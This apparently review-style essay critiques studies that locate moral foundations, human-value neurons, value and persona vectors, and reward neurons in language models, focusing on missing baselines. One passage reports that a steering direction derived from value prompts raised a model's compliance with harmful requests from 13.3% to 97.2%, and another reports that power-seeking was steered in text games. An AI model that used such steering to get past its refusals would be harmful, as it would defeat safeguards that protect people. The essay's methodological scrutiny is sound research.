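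In an independent study, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) contrasted violations of moral foundations with violations of social conventions, which are a closer control than neutral text. They used about 200 short scenarios per category, most of them written by a language model and all reviewed by people. To check for emotional tone, they scored every scenario with a standard word-based measure of sentiment. Average scores ranged from −0.19 for authority to +0.21 for loyalty, compared with +0.01 for social conventions, so the moral scenarios were not uniformly more negative. But the scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.31 in the moral categories and only 0.13 for social conventions. The moral scenarios therefore seem to contain more emotional wording, both positive and negative, which would still confound the contrast.

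Yu and colleagues also tested their directions on natural text, using Reddit posts that people had labelled. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, while all of Reblitz-Richardson's models come from one family and have at most 7 billion. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the seven models that had not been further trained to follow instructions scored above 0.55 for every foundation, and the best of them averaged 0.66. These scores are for the best layer among those where the difference had the expected sign. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the difference had the wrong sign in a third of layers on average. Near-perfect accuracy on generated pairs clearly doesn't carry over to Reddit posts, though lower scores are to be expected because the posts are longer and messier than matched pairs.

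A moral direction may also respond to other kinds of value. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) subtracted the average activation for 48 bad acts from the average for 48 good ones. The resulting directions did not correlate significantly with the size of animals, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather, so they passed a test against arbitrary concepts. Yet in almost all the models examined, the positions of sentences along the moral direction correlated with their positions along directions for grammaticality or price.

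The models' answers showed the same overlap. People's ratings of morality and grammaticality were almost uncorrelated (0.05) across 68 sentences, while Qwen2.5 7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, this model rated the grammar of a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77. Reversing the moral direction in the model's activity made its ratings of grammar and price more accurate. Cho and colleagues report that pleasantness did not explain the overlap between morality and price, which counts somewhat against a purely emotional account. The overlap they found doesn't contradict the low cosines in the non-moral battery, because that battery compared grammaticality with tense and topic, not with care or fairness.

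Reblitz-Richardson also intervened on the moral directions in OLMo-2 7B. Removing a foundation's direction affected text about that foundation more than text about the others, and adding it had a larger effect at higher strengths. But Reblitz-Richardson did not test random directions for comparison and treats the result as preliminary. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), steering with a pleasantness direction had less effect than steering with the strongest random direction until the researchers removed variation found in neutral text.

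### Whether the foundations form two groups

Moral Foundations Theory predicts two clusters of foundations: care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together. If the model reflected this division, directions for foundations in the same cluster would be more similar than directions for foundations in different clusters. At layer 7 of the 1B model, the average cosine similarity was 0.265 within clusters and 0.260 between them.

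Reblitz-Richardson compared the predicted division with every other way of splitting the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten such divisions, including the predicted one, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, and even a perfect match with the theory couldn't have reached 0.05. The observed p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. Eight concepts split into two groups of four would allow 35 divisions and a minimum p-value of 0.029.

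The paper also calls the pairing of care and sanctity the most consistent structure, because a clustering algorithm grouped them at 10 of 16 layers. The cosines don't support this. In all three layers for which the paper lists them, care and sanctity are less similar than the average pair, and in two of the three, loyalty and authority are the most similar pair. The cosines agree better with the results of Yu and colleagues, who found loyalty and authority close together in all 14 models. Sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12 of them, which also conflicts with the predicted grouping.

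### Moral content across 64 experts

In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for moral content in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers has 64 small networks, called experts, and a router that selects eight of them for each token. If a few experts specialised in morality, researchers could monitor or modify just those. Reblitz-Richardson bypassed the router, gave all 64 experts in a layer the same averaged activations and trained a probe on each expert's output.

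Of the 1,024 probes, 1,020 exceeded 75% accuracy, and the other four reached at least 72%. In layer 14, accuracy averaged 93%, with a minimum of 84%. Accuracy was similarly uniform across probes at each of 11 points during training. Success at detecting moral content was therefore not limited to probes on a small set of experts.

This doesn't show that every expert processes moral content. All the experts in a layer received the same input, which probably already contained the distinction, since probes on the model's layers reached up to 99%. An expert with random weights might preserve enough of it for a probe to succeed. Running the same probes on randomised experts would show how much the trained ones add.

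The paper's summary measure is also less sensitive than it appears. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was at most 0.023 in every layer, and the paper suggests that strong specialisation would give more than 0.20. But the coefficient can't exceed about 0.17 when all accuracies lie between 50% and 100%, and it would be only 0.07 if 5 of 64 experts had perfect accuracy and the rest guessed. The individual accuracies are therefore better evidence of uniformity.

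The router results are harder to interpret. The largest difference in an expert's average routing probability between moral and neutral sentences was 1.8 percentage points, which Reblitz-Richardson calls negligible. But with 64 experts, the average probability is only 1.6%, so the difference could be substantial for that expert. In one layer, the averages for 19 experts differed by more than half a percentage point. The non-moral battery could provide the missing baseline here too, by showing how much a change of tense or topic shifts the same probabilities.

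## Neurons said to encode human values

Reblitz-Richardson's probes detect whether a text has moral content. Other researchers make the stronger claim that particular neurons determine which human values a model expresses. Their interventions on these neurons change what models write. But in their main experiments, the two main studies don't compare these neurons with ones selected using an unrelated contrast, so they don't show that the neurons are more closely related to values than to topic, style or playing a role.

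Both studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which he tested in 20 countries. It describes ten values, or broad goals that guide people's choices, including Security, Achievement, Power and Benevolence (care for the people close to you). Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values such as Benevolence and Universalism tend to go together and opposite values such as Benevolence and Achievement tend to conflict. The circle has four larger regions, Openness to Change, Self-Transcendence, Conservation and Self-Enhancement. Psychologists measure a person's priorities with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which contains 40 short descriptions of people. Respondents rate on a six-point scale how much each person is like them.

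### How ValueLocate selects neurons

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called ValueLocate in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*. For each of Schwartz's four regions, GPT-4o wrote 80 descriptions of a person who holds the values and 80 of a person with the opposite outlook. It was instructed to leave out the names and keywords of the values. The model under study reads one description, takes on that outlook and answers a question about an everyday dilemma.

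For every prompt, Su and colleagues add up a neuron's activation over all tokens and note whether the sum is positive. The neuron's score is

δ = p⁺ − p⁻,

where p⁺ is the share of prompts with a positive sum under the value descriptions, and p⁻ is the share under the opposite ones. A neuron counts as value-related if δ is at least 3 percentage points in either direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, under 0.4% of the 14,336 neurons in each layer met this criterion, or at most 57 per layer.

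Su and colleagues conclude that a small subset of neurons strongly influences value orientation. But the small number is partly a product of the score, which registers only changes of sign. Take two invented neurons:

| Neuron | Sum under value descriptions | Sum under opposite descriptions | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always about 40 | Always about 20 | 0 |
| B | Slightly above zero in 54% of prompts, otherwise slightly below | Slightly above zero in 50% of prompts, otherwise slightly below | 4 points |

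Neuron A responds twice as strongly to the value descriptions, but ValueLocate ignores it. It selects neuron B, which barely responds.

The 3-point threshold is also not based on a null distribution. The dataset has about 3,750 prompts for each region. If these were all independent, 0.9% of neurons like B would pass the threshold with shuffled labels. But the prompts reuse the same 80 descriptions on each side, roughly 47 times each. If only the description determined the sign, about 70% of such neurons would pass with the descriptions' labels shuffled. The reported share is below both figures, so most neurons must have sums that are nearly always positive or nearly always negative. The neurons that pass could include many chance results, and only a run with the descriptions' labels shuffled would show how many.

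Su and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 points because text quality had stabilised there while value scores were still fairly high. When they lowered the threshold, they edited more neurons and the value scores rose further, so neurons outside the selected 0.4% also seem to affect the expressed values.

### What the edits change

To strengthen a value, Su and colleagues multiply the activation of each positively scored neuron by 1 + 2δ, which is 1.06 at the threshold and 1.4 when δ is 20 points. They also set any positive activation of a negatively scored neuron to zero. To weaken the value, they swap the two groups. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how strongly the answers reflect the value.

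When Su and colleagues edited 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 selected neurons, the ratings rose steadily. Editing the same number of random neurons changed little. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the editing rule leaves any neuron with a δ below 3 points unchanged. A random set of 50 would contain 0.2 neurons above the threshold on average, so if they applied the rule as written, they usually edited no neurons in the control. They describe the manipulations as the same but don't specify which δ they used for the random neurons.

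Their comparison with three other selection methods is more informative. LPIP was designed to find neurons that store facts, QRNCA neurons relevant to a query, and CGVST neurons specific to a task, so none of the three was designed to find values. The table shows the ratings for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the four regions.

| Method | Value strengthened | Value weakened | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
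| ValueLocate | 4.38 | 1.89 | 2.49 |
| CGVST | 4.10 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| LPIP | 3.99 | 2.09 | 1.90 |
| QRNCA | 3.99 | 2.16 | 1.83 |

The other methods achieved 74% to 82% of ValueLocate's effect, but Su and colleagues don't report how much their chosen neurons overlap with ValueLocate's. If the neurons are mostly different, then many different sets can shift the values a model expresses, and ValueLocate's set is only somewhat better. The agreement would support ValueLocate's selection if the methods mostly chose the same neurons.

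The edits show that the selected neurons can influence the answers. General damage is an unlikely explanation, since reversing the edit moves the ratings the other way. What the neurons contribute is less clear, because every prompt tells the model to adopt a character. The selected neurons could carry any feature of that character into the answer, including its tone or typical activities. Most random neurons don't respond to the descriptions at all, so neurons selected by almost any contrast between two characters should outperform them.

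### Intrinsic and prompted values

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, ask whether a model expresses a value the same way spontaneously as when instructed to. (They are a different group from the one that compared neurons for social and physical reasoning.) They had each model answer 26,334 opening questions from real conversations with chatbots, with and without an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each condition, the value vector is the average activation for answers that expressed the value minus the average for those that didn't.

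The two groups of answers respond to different questions, so topic is a confound. In the published example for Achievement, the answer that expresses the value is about how to get a higher salary, and the one that doesn't is about how to stop tying self-worth to productivity. Frequent words in answers steered with the intrinsic Achievement vector included "work" and "project", so the vector may partly represent the topic of work.

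The prompted vectors have a different confound, because when a model is told to prioritise Achievement, an answer that expresses Achievement also follows the instruction. Han and colleagues found evidence of this. They subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each value, and the ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.476. Steering along their average made models more obedient in general. On one set of harmful requests, with a system prompt that encouraged compliance, it raised the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 13.3% to 97.2%. The contrast about values had therefore captured a direction that affects compliance with requests unrelated to those values.

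Both kinds of vector raised the target value's score on the questionnaire. The table shows the change for Qwen2.5 7B on the six-point scale, averaged over ten values and five languages. The second column uses each vector with its component along the other removed.

| Vector | Whole vector | Without the component along the other |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.47 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.62 |

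The prompted vector keeps 73% of its effect without the direction it has in common with spontaneous expression. In free-form answers, it keeps half.

Han and colleagues extracted the vectors from English answers only, so their success in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend only on English words. Topic or obedience could still explain it, since either could also carry over between languages. A test in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that scores harmful conduct, comes closer to separating values from one another. Steering with the Power vectors increased power-seeking by 6.6% to 11.3%, while the Benevolence vectors reduced it by about 3%. The same procedure produced all the vectors, so the opposite effects must come from differences between the two values or their typical contexts.

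### From value vectors to value neurons

Han and colleagues project each neuron's output weights onto the plane spanned by the intrinsic and prompted vectors, and keep the 15% of neurons with the longest projections. They call a neuron "shared" if its projection lies within 30 degrees of the main direction common to both vectors, and "unique" if it lies within 30 degrees of the direction that separates them.

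A top-15% rule selects 15% of neurons for any contrast, including cooking against sport. It is also lenient. If output weights were equally long and pointed in random directions, a neuron in a model with 3,584 coordinates would qualify with only 0.1% of its output weights' squared length in the plane. Real output weights differ in length, and the score doesn't correct for this, so neurons with large output weights tend to rank highly for every contrast. Amplifying these neurons is likely to change the output more than amplifying random ones.

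Scaling up the selected neurons had mixed results. The table again gives average changes on the questionnaire over five languages.

| Neurons | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | +1.44 | +0.72 | −0.44 |
| Unique to intrinsic expression | +0.39 | +0.47 | −0.44 |
| Unique to prompted expression | +0.86 | +0.64 | −0.37 |

In the smallest model, the edits raised the scores in English but lowered them in the other four languages. The main comparisons don't include random neurons, so it is unclear how much of the gain in the larger models depends on which neurons were amplified.

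Some automatically generated descriptions of the selected neurons fit the claim well. Among shared neurons, the descriptions for Security mention institutional risk and safety, and those for Universalism mention collective welfare. But only 8.7% of the neurons selected with a stricter top-1% rule had descriptions with a recognisable value-related meaning, and only 5.0% did under a top-30% rule. Even the 8.7% should be compared with the rate among randomly chosen neurons, since some of those would also respond to words like "threat" or "success".

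Han and colleagues also report that the shared directions for the ten values reproduce Schwartz's circle. The fit for the four regions has an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7. If this compares four group centres with four evenly spaced points on a circle, it is weak evidence. The comparison allows rotation, scaling and reflection, so four randomly placed points would average an R² of 0.5 and reach 0.6 about a third of the time. The arrangement of all ten values is better evidence because it fit significantly better than random baselines. The directions that separate intrinsic from prompted expression did not reproduce the circle. But the circle could also reflect ordinary similarity of meaning, since texts about kindness to friends resemble texts about kindness to strangers. Repeating the analysis with word counts from the same answers would show how much of the circle comes from the wording.

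### Moral stance and a handful of neurons

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, used neutral prompts as a control. They studied Llama 3 8B with 284 pairs of prompts such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". For each pair, they steered the model along the difference between the two prompts and measured how far its preference shifted between words such as "acceptable" and "wrong". They also steered the model on neutral prompts about subjects such as the weather. They counted a result as a success only if the shift was in the expected direction and larger than 95% of the shifts on neutral prompts.

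The success rate was 20.1% at the highest strength, 1.2, but Liga and Yu had set the threshold using strengths of at most 1.0. At a strength of 1.0, the success rate was 3.5%, while by construction 5% of the neutral shifts exceed the threshold in one direction or the other. At comparable strengths, then, steering passed the threshold no more often on moral prompts than on neutral prompts about the weather.

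The results for individual neurons look much stronger. Nudging the five neurons with the largest contrast in each tested late layer moved the preference on all 284 pairs, and reversing the nudge moved it back every time. However, Liga and Yu first tested each neuron with a small push and reversed its sign if the preference moved the wrong way. Random neurons with signs chosen this way would usually also push in the intended direction, and reversing them would usually undo the effect. Their threshold for neurons was also half as high. A comparison with random neurons would show whether the size of the effect is unusual, but Liga and Yu leave random and shuffled controls to future work.

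### Neurons that predict reward

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) uses "value neuron" in the reinforcement learning sense, where the value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from then on. In this paper, the value is the probability that the model will answer correctly if it continues from the current text. Evidence for these neurons therefore does not support claims about human values such as Benevolence or Power.

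Xu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict this probability from the coordinates of one layer's output. They kept the 1% of coordinates with the largest total weights, about 36 in Qwen2.5 7B. These predicted success about as well as the full set did.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the selection is stable by measuring the overlap between selections with the Jaccard index, as in the tests of hallucination neurons. The overlap between the selections from the original Qwen model and a version trained further by reinforcement learning was 28.3%, compared with 0.5% for two sets drawn uniformly at random. The selections thus shared about 44% of their coordinates, compared with 1% by chance.

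Uniform random selection is an easy baseline to beat, because probes for different properties might all favour the coordinates with unusually large activations. Xu and colleagues partly checked for this with a probe trained to predict the next token. The coordinates it selected overlapped with those selected for reward by only 0.7%, or about one coordinate in every two layers. This is much better evidence than the comparison with uniform selection, although it comes from only one alternative probe.

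Question length would be a useful second alternative to test, because longer questions are often harder, and a probe applied before the model starts to answer may predict success from how difficult the question looks. Across four models and two benchmarks, the selected neurons predicted success with an average score of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing, and question length alone averaged 0.62. In Qwen3.5 0.8B, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks. If a probe for question length selected many of the same neurons, their stability would be little evidence that they encode reward.

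Setting the selected 1% of coordinates in a single layer to zero reduced accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Accuracy was 74.6% when random coordinates were set to zero instead, and 76.4% when the next-token probe chose them. The selected coordinates therefore matter for solving these problems. In one of the layers, removing them had little effect on factual recall. But the recall questions need only short answers, while mathematics requires a long chain of steps, so the ablation may disrupt long answers rather than an estimate of reward. Xu and colleagues call their intervention results preliminary. They list large activations and the stability of the selection across probes as unresolved concerns, and thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication.

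### Which baselines the studies ran

The table lists the baselines in each study's main experiments.

| Baseline | Su and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Liga and Yu | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random units | Yes, 10 to 50 neurons | Not for neuron edits | Future work | Yes |
| Shuffled labels | No | Only when comparing the diversity of answers | Future work | No |
| Unrelated contrast | No | No, but compares values with one another | No, but steers neutral prompts | Yes, a next-token probe |
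| Wording | Descriptions omit keywords | Tests in other languages | Pairs differ by a few words | Question length as a rival predictor |
| Randomised network | No | No | No | No |

The only study with an unrelated selection isn't about human values. The randomised network is the least urgent omission, because a network with random weights can't write answers for a judge to rate. It would still be useful for the selection step, because ValueLocate's scores include activations on the description itself, and different words produce different activations even in an untrained network.

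### What cooking against sport would have to show

Adding an unrelated contrast to ValueLocate would be simple. A researcher could write 80 descriptions of people who love cooking and 80 of people who love sport, with the same length and format as the value descriptions. The model would take on each character and answer the same questions, and the researcher would apply the same 3-point threshold. To support the claim that the Conservation neurons encode Conservation, the results would have to look like this:

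| Measurement | Result needed |
|---|---|
| Overlap between the Conservation and cooking selections | No higher than between two unrelated selections |
| Conservation rating after editing the cooking neurons | Much smaller change than after editing the Conservation neurons |
| Mentions of cooking and sport after editing the Conservation neurons | Little change |

If a contrast between cooking and sport also selected under 0.4% of neurons in each layer, the low share would result from the selection threshold rather than from anything specific to values.

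The contrast between formal and informal language is a closer control, especially for Conservation, which includes politeness, obedience and respect for tradition. A person with these values may well speak formally, and the judge may rate a formal answer as more conservative. If editing the formality neurons raised the Conservation rating almost as much as editing the Conservation neurons did, the original result could mainly reflect style. The researcher could then have the judge rate only the course of action the answer recommends. If the question were whether to leave a family business, and editing the Conservation neurons changed the advice while editing the formality neurons only made the answer more polite, the difference would support the claim about values.

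The researcher would need a pool of unrelated contrasts, as in the calibration procedure described earlier. For Han and colleagues' vectors, the natural way to get one would be to sort the same answers by topic and extract a vector for each topic. If the Achievement vector raised the questionnaire score no more than the vector for a topic such as work did, it would not be specific to Achievement.

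### Emotion and persona vectors

AI companies also look for human-like traits in their own models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models, has internal representations of emotion concepts. In its summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Anthropic suggests this is because training pushes models to act like a character with human-like characteristics, so they may develop internal machinery that emulates parts of human psychology. Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't rerun the analysis with a contrast of their own and have to rely on Anthropic to run such controls.

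*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tests similar claims on three open models that process images and text. It derives emotion vectors from images of faces and adds them to the models' activity. For comparison, it also adds random vectors and vectors perpendicular to the emotion directions, all of the same length as the emotion vectors. These controls had average effects of at most 0.31 in either direction. Random vectors are expected to have average effects near zero, so the stronger evidence comes from using each emotion as a control for the others. The emotion vectors affected the matching emotion differently from competing ones, while the random and perpendicular vectors did not.

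Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits. Han and colleagues compared their value vectors for Qwen2.5 7B with the altruism and forgiveness vectors from Chen and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* (2025). The table shows the cosine similarities.

| Trait | Benevolence, intrinsic | Benevolence, prompted | Power, intrinsic | Power, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
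| Forgiveness | 0.37 | 0.39 | −0.21 | 0.09 |

Benevolence is closer to both traits than Power is, as it should be. But prompted Power still has a similarity of 0.23 with altruism, although the two have little in common as values. Han and colleagues note that the persona vectors also come from prompts that assign a character, which could explain the resemblance. For the 0.42 of prompted Benevolence, 0.23 is therefore a better baseline than the zero expected of random directions.
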